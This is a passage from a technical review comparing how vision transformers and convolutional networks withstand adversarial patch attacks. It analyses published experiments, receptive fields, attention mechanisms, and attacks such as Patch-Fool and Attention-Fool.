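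Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that patches still defeat newer transformers, but it rarely includes a fair comparison with CNNs. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports tests on ViT-B/16 and on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. The patches were 40 to 50 pixels on a side, or 3% to 5% of a 224×224 image. The defence raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 75.0 points to 77.9% in one test and by 52.2 points to 76.8% in another, so the undefended model kept only about 3% and 25%. Cools and colleagues attacked four transformers, and the newest, DINOv3, missed 65% of the people in the test images. Neither study attacked a CNN classifier alongside the transformers. The 2026 comparison by Kumar and Agarwal included both transformers and CNNs, but its ready-made patches had been optimised only on CNNs.

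*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) still describes the literature on transformers and CNNs as conflicting. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Gu and colleagues' matched test, which used token-sized patches optimised against each model, on current transformers and CNNs.

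## The case that training matters more than the type of network

A trained network's behaviour depends on both its architecture and its training recipe, which covers the data, the number of passes over it (epochs), the optimiser that updates the weights, and the augmentation (random changes to the training images). Transformers and CNNs are usually trained with different recipes. Some researchers therefore argue that many comparisons attribute the recipe's effects to architecture, and that a well-trained CNN resists attacks about as well as a transformer.

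### Retraining ResNet-50

Bai, Mei and colleagues provide the main evidence in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). They object that earlier studies compared ResNet-50 to a Base ViT with more than three times as many parameters, and trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 to the similarly sized DeiT-small and trained both on standard ImageNet for 100 epochs. At first only DeiT-small received strong augmentation, because it otherwise overfits. Accuracy on clean images was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-small.

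Bai and colleagues then ran the Texture Patch Attack, which builds patches from a ready-made dictionary of textures. The attacker could place four patches covering up to 10% of the image, and any wrong class counted as a success. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-small kept 47.7%.

Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation caused the gap. DeiT-small's training recipe used three kinds of augmentation. RandAug applies random operations such as rotations and colour changes, MixUp blends two whole images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. They retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three.

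| Model | Augmentation | No attack | Texture Patch Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug, MixUp | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug, CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
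| DeiT-small | all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

ResNet-50 was about as robust as DeiT-small when trained with the same augmentation, which closed the 28-point gap. Most of the improvement came from CutMix. MixUp helped on its own but reduced robustness when added to CutMix. Under a stronger attack with ten patches, ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy and DeiT-small 28.9%. Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust than CNNs against patch attacks.

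The near-tie under identical augmentation is better evidence than ResNet-50's lead. ResNet-50's 52.4% comes from the best of eight training recipes, chosen by its score under the attack itself, whereas DeiT-small had only one. DeiT-small might also have done better without MixUp.

### Why CutMix might help

CutMix makes a training image and its label from two labelled images, A and B:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x_A + m ⊙ x_B

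y′ = (1 − λ) y_A + λ y_B

Here m marks a random rectangle and λ is the share of the image it covers. The first line is the formula for inserting an adversarial patch, with a piece of another photograph as the content. The second line trains the network to give the inserted piece influence in proportion to its area. If the rectangle covers 10% of the image, the network should still assign 90% probability to the original class. If a network learned this perfectly, for any content, a small patch would not change the predicted class.

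Bai and colleagues conjecture that CutMix works because it resembles a patch attack. Their table shows that CutMix works, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The pasted rectangle comes from an ordinary photograph that wasn't chosen to fool the network, so CutMix prepares a network for typical foreign content, not for the worst content an attacker could find. CutMix may work especially well against patches made of textures.

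More recently, Kumar and Agarwal tried RandAugment and Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, when training a ViT-based detector to recognise patched images. They attribute the detector's success on unseen patches mainly to its training objective, not to augmentation. Detecting a patch is a different task from classifying the image correctly despite it.

### Natural changes and newer CNNs

Bai and colleagues limit their claim about training to adversarial attacks. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, DeiT-small scored 12.2% and the best-trained ResNet-50 only 6.3%. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-small's outputs didn't close the gap. Bai and colleagues attribute DeiT-small's advantage on these photographs to the transformer's architecture. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that DeiT copes better with natural corruption even when the training recipes match.

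Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, question even that advantage. They compared ViT and Swin with ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows many of the transformer's design choices but has no attention. In one test, they replaced the background of each photograph and measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from an image of a different class rather than the same class. The Base ConvNeXt lost 3.5 points, the Base ViT 4.3 and the Base Swin 4.5. They found no clear winner overall and warn against crediting self-attention whenever a transformer does better. They studied natural variation and the reliability of a model's confidence, so their results are only indirect evidence about patches. In the one-token test by Joshi and colleagues, however, ConvNeXt V2 beat the plain transformers.

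Pinto and colleagues also have a different idea of a fair comparison. Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped some of its regularisation, which Pinto and colleagues say made DeiT underperform significantly. Pinto's group kept each model's standard recipe. Using the same recipe isolates the effect of architecture under that recipe, while using separate recipes shows what a user who picks the best available model would get. Neither method shows how a network would behave under every reasonable recipe.

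### Normalisation and other small settings

The ResNet-18 experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that details unrelated to attention can matter a lot. The supplement to their paper, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, gives results for all four combinations of using or omitting weight standardisation (which rescales the filters' weights) and group normalisation (which rescales groups of feature maps).

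| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, one patch |
|---|---|---|
| neither technique | 93.4% | 35.9% |
| weight standardisation | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| group normalisation | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| both | 93.8% | 71.1% |

The two techniques together nearly doubled the fooling rate. The 35-point spread is slightly larger than the 31-point gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although the datasets are too different for an exact comparison. Input size mattered less, with fooling rates of 35.9%, 42.2% and 39.2% for images 32, 48 and 64 pixels wide. Gu and colleagues call the two techniques part of the training setting, but they could as easily be called architecture. Some CNNs use them and others don't, so a single ResNet does not represent all CNNs well.

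Robustness can depend on settings outside the network's layers. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of CLIP's transformers under random noise to the constants that rescale each colour channel before the image enters the network. Replacing them with the constants common in other ViTs reduced that weakness.

### Four transformers with different pre-training

If training matters most, transformers with the same architecture should differ widely in how vulnerable they are to patches, and Cools and colleagues found that their four ViT-B/16 models did. When they adapted the models to recognise people, they froze the first eight of the 12 layers, so most of each model kept its original pre-training. They optimised the patches with simulated creases like those in clothing.

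| Model | Pre-training | Clean accuracy | People missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21k version | with labels | 99.4% | 40.04% |
| ViT, standard version | with labels | 99.4% | 66.40% |
| DINOv3 | without labels | 94.2% or 81.0% | 65.17% |
| DINO | without labels | 95.8% | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues conclude that more varied pre-training data made the ImageNet-21k model more robust. They describe the standard version as trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, but Google appears to have trained the released model of that name on ImageNet-21k first and then tuned it on ImageNet-1k, so the two may not differ in the amount of pre-training data. The study's four models also differ in several ways at once, so their results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the training method.

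The experiment has other limits. The task has only two classes, so a model that misses a person can only choose the other class. Even the smallest patches had roughly 60 times the area of a token, and Cools and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, so some misses may have happened just because the patch hid the person. They also list a different number of optimisation steps for each model, from 3,024 to 5,328, so the attacks may not have been equally strong.

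DINOv3's result is the hardest to interpret. Its clean accuracy is 81.0% in one table and 94.2% in another. In the first table, it missed 31.4% of the people even without a patch. The attack success rate includes people the model would have missed anyway, so if the first table is right, the patch added only about 34 points to DINOv3's miss rate, fewer than it added for the ImageNet-21k model.

Other results, though not about patches, also suggest that pre-training without labels gives no general protection. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that DINO's method makes a classifier no safer against adversarial examples than ordinary supervised training does. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) calls DINOv2 extremely vulnerable to faint changes across the whole image.

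### Why a gap remained after matched training

Gu and colleagues also matched the training, using DeiT's full recipe for both networks, and one patched token still fooled DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50. This result counts against the claim that training matters more, but the two studies attacked their networks in very different ways.

| | Bai and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
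| Patch content | textures from a dictionary | any valid pixel values |
| Optimisation | texture search | 10,000 gradient steps |
| Area | up to 10% of the image | 0.5% for one token |
| Position | not tied to the token grid | aligned with the token grid |
| Result with matched augmentation | ResNet-50 48.6% accurate, DeiT-small 47.7% | ResNet-50 fooled on 30.6% of images, DeiT-small on 61.5% |

The Texture Patch Attack is much weaker than Gu and colleagues' attack, at least against DeiT-small. It could cover up to 10% of the image, yet DeiT-small kept 47.7% accuracy, about 62% of its clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues fooled the same kind of network on every image with four tokens, about 2% of the area. The Texture Patch Attack is black-box, according to the title of the paper that introduced it, so it doesn't use the model's gradients. An attacker limited to textures also has less control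 over a token's query, key and value than one who can set each pixel. This attack therefore probably measures tolerance of distracting content more than robustness to the worst possible patch. As expected, CutMix improved that tolerance.

The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither group ran the other's attack. Bai and colleagues show that augmentation explains the transformer's advantage under one moderately strong attack, but not that training can remove its disadvantage when an attacker optimises a whole token.

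Training both networks with the same recipe can still favour one of them. Bai and colleagues found this in adversarial training, where a network learns from attacked images. DeiT-small's accuracy under a whole-image attack fell by 8.4 points when they trained it with a CNN's recipe, and ResNet-50's training collapsed when they used the transformer's optimiser. But the ranking that Gu and colleagues found does not depend on DeiT's recipe alone. Fu and colleagues used the official weights of both models, and DeiT-small still kept only about 6% accuracy with one patched token, against 24% for ResNet-50.

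Some researchers suspect that the weakness is built into transformers. *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch* (2023) attributes it to self-attention over separate squares of the image, which may become overly sensitive to changes in a few of them. This is a hypothesis, and testing it against the training view requires changing a transformer's training and then attacking single tokens.

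### Adversarial training

Adversarial training provides part of that test. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-small against whole-image changes of at most 4/255 per pixel. Under a 100-step attack, ResNet-50 kept 32.3% accuracy and DeiT-small kept 40.3%. When they replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use, its accuracy under attack rose to 40.3%, the same as DeiT-small's. They did not use adversarial training in their patch test.

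Fu and colleagues used the Patch-Fool patch attack on adversarially trained versions of DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18. However, they had trained these networks against whole-image changes of up to 4/255 rather than against patches.

| Model | Adversarial training | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | no | 72.0% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-tiny | yes | 66.4% | 22.5% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
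| ResNet-18 | no | 71.8% | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 60.1% | 23.5% | 11.6% | 2.7% |

With one token patched, adversarial training raised DeiT-tiny's accuracy by 18.5 points, about twice the original gap between it and ResNet-18. The remaining one-point gap amounts to 25 of 2,500 images and could be due to chance. With two tokens patched, ResNet-18 kept nearly twice as much accuracy as DeiT-tiny, and its lead in points grew.

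The training lowered accuracy on clean images by 11.7 points for ResNet-18 and 5.7 points for DeiT-tiny, so the two networks were no longer equally accurate. If the attack corrected no wrong answers, one patched token fooled the trained DeiT-tiny on 66% of the images it had classified correctly, and the trained ResNet-18 on 61%. Doubling the pixel change permitted in training from 2/255 to 4/255 raised DeiT-tiny's accuracy under the one-token attack only from 19.8% to 22.5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers need better training schemes or other defences against Patch-Fool.

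## How far one patch's influence spreads

Even with matched training, an adversarial patch the size of one token fooled DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50. The usual explanation is global attention, which lets a single layer combine information from the whole image, using weights that depend on the image. A network can have either property without the other. If the long reach is the cause, a network with the same reach but fixed weights should be about as vulnerable as DeiT, whereas it should be less vulnerable if the image-dependent weights are the cause.

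### Through a convolutional network

A unit in a CNN can react to a patch only if the patch overlaps its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of that field for a stack of layers:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Pooling layers count the same way as convolutions. Because the strides multiply, a late layer widens the receptive field much more than an early layer with the same filter.

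In ResNet-50, the first filter is 7 pixels wide and has a stride of 2. The pooling layer after it is 3 wide, which adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels and makes the receptive field 11 pixels wide. The pooling layer also has a stride of 2, so neighbouring units are then 4 pixels apart. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 layers of 3×3 filters, and the distance between units doubles from one stage to the next. Each 3×3 layer therefore adds 8 pixels in the first stage and 64 in the last, while the 1×1 filters add nothing. The final receptive field is 483 pixels wide, the figure Araujo and colleagues list, which is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

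The same arithmetic gives the approximate share of positions in each stage's output that a 16×16 patch can affect at all.

| Output of | Receptive field | Patch in the centre | Patch in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| stage 1 | 35 pixels | 5% | 2% |
| stage 2 | 99 pixels | 26% | 8% |
| stage 3 | 291 pixels | 100% | 52% |
| stage 4 | 483 pixels | 100% | 100% |

A patch anywhere in the image can, in principle, affect every final unit of a ResNet-50. A transformer has the same reach but gets it earlier, because its first layer connects all positions, while ResNet-50 needs most of its depth to do so.

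In practice the influence is much more local than these figures suggest. In a stack of three 3×3 layers, the pixel at the centre of the 7×7 field can reach the output along 49 different paths, and a pixel in the corner of the field along only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence as the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. They showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the influence follows a bell curve that fades quickly away from the centre. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. For n layers with filters of width k and equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

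√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

Fifteen 3×3 layers have a theoretical receptive field 31 pixels wide, but the influence within it has a standard deviation of only 3.2 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 13 pixels. The theoretical field grows in proportion to depth, but the effective field grows only with the square root of depth, so it fills a smaller fraction of the theoretical field as layers are added.

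Training widens the effective field, but it stays smaller than the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every part of a street scene. Units in its top layer had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels, but their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. Strides enlarged the effective field, while skip connections shrank it.

A patch in a ResNet should therefore disturb nearby units strongly and distant ones weakly. But the effective receptive field describes the average response to tiny changes in a pixel, and an attacker makes large changes chosen for one image, so the field is not a hard limit on an attacker.

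Pooling also affects the spread. In max pooling, unusually large values from a patch displace neighbouring values. At the end of the network, ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions of its last feature map with fixed, equal weights, so a change at one position moves the average by 1/49 of that change. To change the prediction, the attacker must change many positions or push a few to extreme values. Both are possible, since four patched tokens fooled ResNet-50 on 87% of images.

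### Through one attention layer

An attention layer has no such fixed share. In a 224×224 image, each query is compared with 197 keys. If 196 of them score 0 and the patch's key scores ln 196, about 5.28, the softmax exponentiates these scores to 1 and 196. The patch then receives 196 / (196 + 196), or half of the attention, and each of the other keys receives about 0.26%. If the same happens for every query, half of what each token takes in from that attention head comes from one 16×16 square.

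The patch changes a token's update in two ways. Let wⱼ and vⱼ be the attention weights and values for the clean image, let w′ⱼ and v′ⱼ be those for the patched image, and let k be the patched token. In the first layer only the value of token k differs, so

change in the update = wₖ(v′ₖ − vₖ) + Σ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ)v′ⱼ

The first term is the value path, in which the patch changes the content sent from its position while the attention weight there stays the same. The second term is the weight path, in which the patch changes how much attention each token receives. With equal weights, wₖ is 1/197, so the value path carries only 0.5% of the change in the patch's value. The weight path can raise the patch's share of attention a hundredfold, as in the example above. A CNN's convolutions have a value path but no weight path.

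A transformer's attention can reach every token, but in a trained model not every head uses that range in the low layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance between a query and the tokens it attends to, and found that some heads attend to most of the image in the lowest layers while others stay local. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture in low layers and almost entirely global heads in high ones. They also found that the effective receptive field grew gradually in a ResNet, while in a ViT it was already larger in the low layers and became much more global about halfway through.

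Most of those ViTs were pretrained on JFT-300M. When Raghu and colleagues trained large ViTs on standard ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally. DeiT is also trained only on ImageNet, so a patch's influence may spread faster in its early layers than in those of a ViT pretrained on a much larger dataset. However, Raghu and colleagues didn't test DeiT, and its augmentation may change the pattern.

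Skip connections limit the spread because they preserve each token's content. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the content carried over with the size of the newly computed content. In the first half of the network, the class token mostly kept its own content while the image tokens took in a lot of new material. In the second half this reversed. Even in the last block, each image token was most similar to its own part of the image, whereas the positions in a ResNet's final map resembled a broad area. On ordinary images, a ViT therefore keeps its tokens more separate than a ResNet keeps its positions, even though its attention is global. A patch that affects the prediction through the class token probably does so mainly in the second half, either directly or through other tokens it has already changed.

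### Evidence that the patch draws attention

To look for the patch's effect in both kinds of network, Gu and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score at every pixel and summed its absolute values over the three colour channels. The sum shows how sensitive the prediction is to small changes there. They then measured the patch's share of the total gradient and how often the largest value fell inside the patch. The table gives the results for the true class.

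| Model | Gradient share, 16×16 | Gradient share, 32×32 | Largest value inside, 16×16 | Largest value inside, 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.42% | 1.40% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| DeiT-small | 1.98% | 5.33% | 8.3% | 8.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 0.74% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04% | 3.97% | 3.67% | 5.90% |

If the gradient were spread evenly, the patch's share of it would equal the patch's share of the image's area, 0.51% for the smaller patch and 2.04% for the larger. Both ResNets are below that level and both DeiTs are above it. For the smaller patch, DeiT-small is at nearly four times that level. The gaps were similar when Gu and colleagues used the gradient for the wrong class the model predicted.

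These figures support a difference between the families, but they don't suggest that the patch dominates the network. About 98% of DeiT-small's gradient still lies outside a 16×16 patch, as does the largest gradient value in more than nine cases out of ten. Gradients can also understate the influence of a successful patch, because the attacker has adjusted it until further small changes bring little gain. The prediction may then depend heavily on the patch but be insensitive to small changes in it. The share of gradient is therefore an imperfect measure of the patch's influence, and it doesn't measure attention weights.

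Gu and colleagues applied attention rollout, which uses the attention weights, to DeiT and found that it highlighted adversarial patches but showed attention moving away from naturally corrupted squares that covered the object. This contrast is useful because both cases involve damage and differ only in the optimised content. The adversarial patch barely stood out in ResNet's averaged feature maps. But the rollout evidence consists of example images and shows only that attention moved when the model failed. The shift could have caused the error, or the patch could have changed the model's internal features in a way that caused both.

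### Where the patch sits

If convolution limits how far a patch's influence spreads, the patch's position should matter more for a CNN than for a transformer. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that fooling rates were highest near the centre on the ResNets and similar everywhere on the DeiTs.

ImageNet's photographs usually have the main object in the middle, so a central patch might succeed only because it covers the object. To test this, Gu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on images whose main object was in a corner. Central patches still fooled it significantly more often than corner patches. They also attacked DeiT-tiny on images with the object centred, and its fooling rates were nearly the same at every patch position. They conclude that the effect of patch position comes from the architecture, probably because central pixels can affect more of a ResNet's units. The calculation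 for ResNet-50 is consistent with this explanation, since a central patch can affect about three times as many positions at the end of the second stage as a corner patch can.

They changed the test images but not the training images. A ResNet trained mostly on centred objects might have learned to rely on the centre, which would make it more vulnerable to a patch there even when the object is elsewhere. This seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a ResNet applies the same filters at every position and gives every position in its final feature map equal weight when averaging.

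Lovisotto and colleagues repeated their attack with the patch moved from the top-left corner to the centre. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images for attacks using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The stronger version of the attack adds momentum, which combines the gradients of successive steps.

| Model | Corner | Centre | Corner, with momentum | Centre, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
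| ResNet-50 | 55.1% | 41.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT-Base | 13.5% | 14.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| DeiT-Base | 36.0% | 44.2% | 16.8% | 20.9% |

Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 14 to 18 points and hardly affected ViT-Base. DeiT-Base became somewhat more robust, so position can matter for a transformer too. When the patch was in the centre and the attack used no momentum, DeiT-Base kept slightly more accuracy than ResNet-50, but the difference was only 27 images. Testing only corner patches therefore overstates the CNN's advantage. With the stronger attack and a central patch, ResNet-50 still kept about 10 points more accuracy than DeiT-Base and almost 29 points more than ViT-Base.

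Uniform sensitivity to position is consistent with every token being able to influence every other. It doesn't show that image-dependent weights matter, because a network with fixed weights could also be equally sensitive to all positions.

### A network with global reach and no attention

MLP-Mixer helps to separate the two properties. In each layer, a small network combines information across all token positions, so the model has the same one-layer reach as a transformer. Its mixing weights are fixed after training, however, so it has a value path but no weight path.

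In the test by Gu and colleagues, one patched token fooled MLP-Mixer only about half as often as DeiT-small, close to the rate for ResNet-50. MLP-Mixer also has global reach, so global reach alone probably does not explain DeiT-small's weakness.

This is better evidence about the cause than a gradient map because it compares how often the models fail. But it still compares only a few whole networks. MLP-Mixer-Base and DeiT-small differ in size, and MLP-Mixer has no class token, so its prediction averages over all the tokens and one bad token counts for less. MLP-Mixer also did better than the transformers in the one-token test by Joshi and colleagues, but those models were trained differently. Reach alone is probably not enough to make a network as weak as DeiT, and something about attention probably adds to the risk.

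### Smoothing the attention

Gu and colleagues also intervened directly on the attention. Their method, Smoothed Attention, divides every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

wⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σ exp(zᵢ / T)

where zⱼ is the score of key j. With T = 2, the patch's score in the earlier example falls from 5.28 to 2.64, and the softmax turns it into 14 instead of 196. The patch's share falls from 1/2 to 14 / (14 + 196), or 1/15. The attacker would have to double the lead in score to get back to half of the attention.

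Gu and colleagues report that this made a ViT more robust to patches at several temperatures and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. It also helped DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid with convolutional layers, but made little difference to Swin, whose attention is windowed. They argue that the improvement verifies their explanation. An intervention can provide stronger evidence than an observation because it changes the attention while keeping the rest of the model the same.

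But the paper doesn't say whether the researchers optimised new patches against the smoothed model. If they reused the old ones, some of the improvement may only mean that a patch made for one set of attention weights works poorly on another. An attacker who knows the temperature could also optimise for it, and the scores have no fixed upper limit to prevent a larger lead.

The argument that smoothing reduces the damage also depends on the patch already dominating attention. Gu and colleagues describe the patch's weight as close to 1, but they don't report measured weights of that size. For a weight of 0.99 among 197 keys, the patch's score would have to be about 9.9 higher than the others, assuming those were equal. Smoothing moves every weight towards 1/197, so it lowers a dominant token's weight but raises the weight of a token that had received little attention. A smoothed transformer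 might therefore be worse at discounting natural damage.

Smoothing also doesn't separate the effects of the value path from those of the weight path. The value path carries the patch's new content in proportion to the attention its position already receives. If some heads already gave that position a large weight on the clean image, raising the temperature would reduce the patch's influence even if the attack hadn't changed the weights. The experiment can therefore show that large attention weights contribute to the failure, but not that the attack created them.

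### Values or weights

Lovisotto and colleagues provide the main reason to doubt that ordinary attacks work by changing the attention weights. By the product rule, the gradient of an attention head has one term for the change in its weights and one for the change in its values. In the early layers of ViT and DeiT, they found that the weight term was typically about 20 times smaller than the value term, based on the median ratio across tokens and heads. They attribute this to the softmax, which has almost no gradient when one score is much larger than the rest.

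An attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss then treats the attention weights as roughly constant. It mostly changes what the patched token sends through the value path and makes little deliberate use of the weight path. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that such attacks tend to miss the weakness in the weights, and that earlier studies probably overestimated how robust transformers are. Their own attack, which directly rewards high attention scores, lowers the accuracy of most of their transformers further. They also cite a method that ignores attention gradients and still attacks transformers effectively, so the value path can be enough.

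The factor of 20 doesn't hold throughout the network. Averaged over 100 images, the weight term in the last of the twelve layers was only about 2 to 10 times smaller, depending on the model. The weight term was larger in the late layers of most ViTs than in those of the DeiTs, and the ViTs were also generally less robust. Lovisotto and colleagues note this connection, but it is based on six models and could have other causes. A few heads with much larger weight gradients could also matter without affecting the median.

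The available effect can be large even when the gradient is small. Suppose again that 196 keys score 0. Raising the patch's score from 0 to 1 increases its weight from 0.5% to 1.4%, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the weight from 22% to 43%. The gradient at the start reflects only the first small gain, so an attacker who follows it may never reach the steep part of the curve. Thousands of steps, as in Gu and colleagues' attack, give a better chance of reaching it than a few hundred. The patch's new content could also alter the keys and queries of later layers, and so shift attention as a side effect of the value path.

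This would reconcile the two papers. Ordinary attacks may start mostly through the values and still end with attention on the patch, as the rollout images show. The MLP-Mixer result also suggests that changes to the attention weights play some part. If the attack on DeiT-small had used only the value path, the model would have behaved much like a network with fixed weights, such as MLP-Mixer, but it failed twice as often. Alternatively, DeiT-small's attention weights on clean images may already give some tokens a large share, which an attacker can exploit without changing the weights.

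A more direct test would run the patched image through the transformer with the attention weights fixed at their values for the clean image. The patch could then influence other tokens only through the value vectors. If the model classified the image correctly, the attack depended on changing the attention weights, and if it still failed, the changed value vectors were enough to cause the error. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Lovisotto and colleagues report this test on their classifiers.

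## Attacks that capture attention through a single token

An attacker who maximises only the cross-entropy loss gets little guidance on how to change a transformer's attention weights, because most of the gradient passes through the values. Two attacks add a term to the loss that grows when other tokens attend to the patch. Patch-Fool (Fu et al., 2022) computes the term from the attention weights, and Attention-Fool (Lovisotto et al., 2022) computes it from the scores that the softmax turns into weights.

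### How Patch-Fool works

Fu and colleagues first compared DeiT-small's attention maps for clean images with its maps for images that an ordinary attack had slightly altered throughout. The maps were similar, even in the deeper layers. The team hypothesised that changing the whole content of one token would disturb attention more, much as replacing one word with a synonym can mislead a language model.

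The attacker first picks the token to replace. Let a(l, h, i, j) be the attention weight that token i gives token j in head h of layer l. The importance of token j in layer l is

s(l, j) = Σ a(l, h, i, j)

where the sum runs over all heads h and all tokens i. The attacker passes the clean image through the model and picks the token with the highest importance in layer 5. In later layers each token has absorbed information from many others, so its importance reveals less about the image square it started from. For DeiT-Base, the choice among the first six layers made little difference, and robust accuracy varied only between 21.0% and 24.0%.

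The attacker then optimises the pixels of that token, p, to maximise

J = J_CE + α Σ a(l, h, i, p)

where J_CE is the cross-entropy loss, α is 0.002, and the sum runs over all layers, heads and tokens. The second term measures how much attention the patch receives in the whole network.

The two terms can conflict, because a change that draws more attention to the patch may also make the true class more likely. Fu and colleagues deal with this using an existing technique called PCGrad. Let g be the gradient of the cross-entropy and gₗ the gradient of the attention term for layer l. The attacker moves the pixels along

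g + α Σ (gₗ − βₗ g), with βₗ = min(0, gₗ · g / |g|²)

If gₗ and g point in broadly the same direction, βₗ is 0 and gₗ stays the same. If they point in opposing directions, the subtraction removes the part of gₗ that would lower the cross-entropy. For example, if the patch had only two adjustable numbers, with g = (1, 0) and gₗ = (−2, 1), then βₗ would be −2 and the corrected attention gradient would be (0, 1), which no longer opposes g. The attack takes 250 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, using a step size that shrinks over time.

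### The benchmark on 2,500 images

Fu and colleagues attacked the official DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker picks tokens at random and when it picks them by attention for DeiT or by saliency map for ResNet. All attacks in the table use only the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | No attack | 1 token, random | 1 token, chosen | 2 tokens, chosen |
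|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 72.02% | 5.21% | 4.01% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.78% | 20.43% | 12.66% | 2.60% |
| DeiT-small | 79.53% | 7.41% | 6.25% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 31.57% | 24.00% | 6.65% |
| DeiT-Base | 81.90% | 24.76% | 22.12% | 1.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 32.09% | 22.64% | 7.41% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that DeiTs are consistently less robust than ResNets of similar size. The evidence is clear for the two smaller pairs, where an attack on one chosen token leaves the ResNet with three to four times the DeiT's accuracy. For the largest pair, the one-token difference is only 13 images out of 2,500. This half-point difference could easily be chance, since their comparison of layers gives a second figure for DeiT-Base, 21.03%, for what appears to be the same attack. With two chosen tokens, the ResNet is again more robust, classifying 185 images correctly against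 DeiT-Base's 33.

DeiT-Base was almost 16 points more accurate than DeiT-small under a one-token attack, while ResNet-152 was no more accurate than ResNet-50. A transformer's size may therefore matter as much as its architecture when the attacker can change only one token.

Choosing the token by attention helped the attacker by only one to three points over choosing it at random. On DeiT-small, choosing by saliency map was worse than choosing at random. An attacker can therefore do nearly as much damage from almost any token as from the most-attended one. On the ResNets, choosing the position helped by eight to nine points.

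A patch made for one position works less well elsewhere in the same image. Fu and colleagues optimised a patch for the central token of each of 128 images, then moved it to every other token. It did considerable damage at neighbouring positions but little at distant ones. The patch content that works must therefore depend on the position or on the surrounding tokens, even though attention connects all tokens equally.

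### What the attention term adds

The next table tests the attention term itself, on DeiT-Base only.

| Loss | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy alone | 22.12% | 1.32% | 0.16% |
| attention term simply added | 63.46% | 16.11% | 1.96% |
| attention term added, with conflicts removed | 18.95% | 1.00% | 0.08% |

When conflicts between the attention and cross-entropy terms were removed, adding the attention term lowered accuracy under a one-token attack by 3.17 points, or 79 images. Without that step, the attack was much weaker than one with no attention term. The scale of the two terms may explain this. If every token gave the patch all of its attention in every head and layer of DeiT-Base, the attention term would reach about 57, while the cross-entropy of a model that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability is only 6.9. The optimiser could then raise the total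 loss by drawing attention to a patch whose content did little to change the predicted class.

Most of Patch-Fool's effect thus comes from unrestricted changes to a whole token. It is also unclear how much the headline comparison depends on the attention term, because the paper reports the same figures for DeiT-tiny (4.01%) and DeiT-small (6.25%) twice, first for cross-entropy alone and later for the standard Patch-Fool attack.

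### Why scores make a better target than weights

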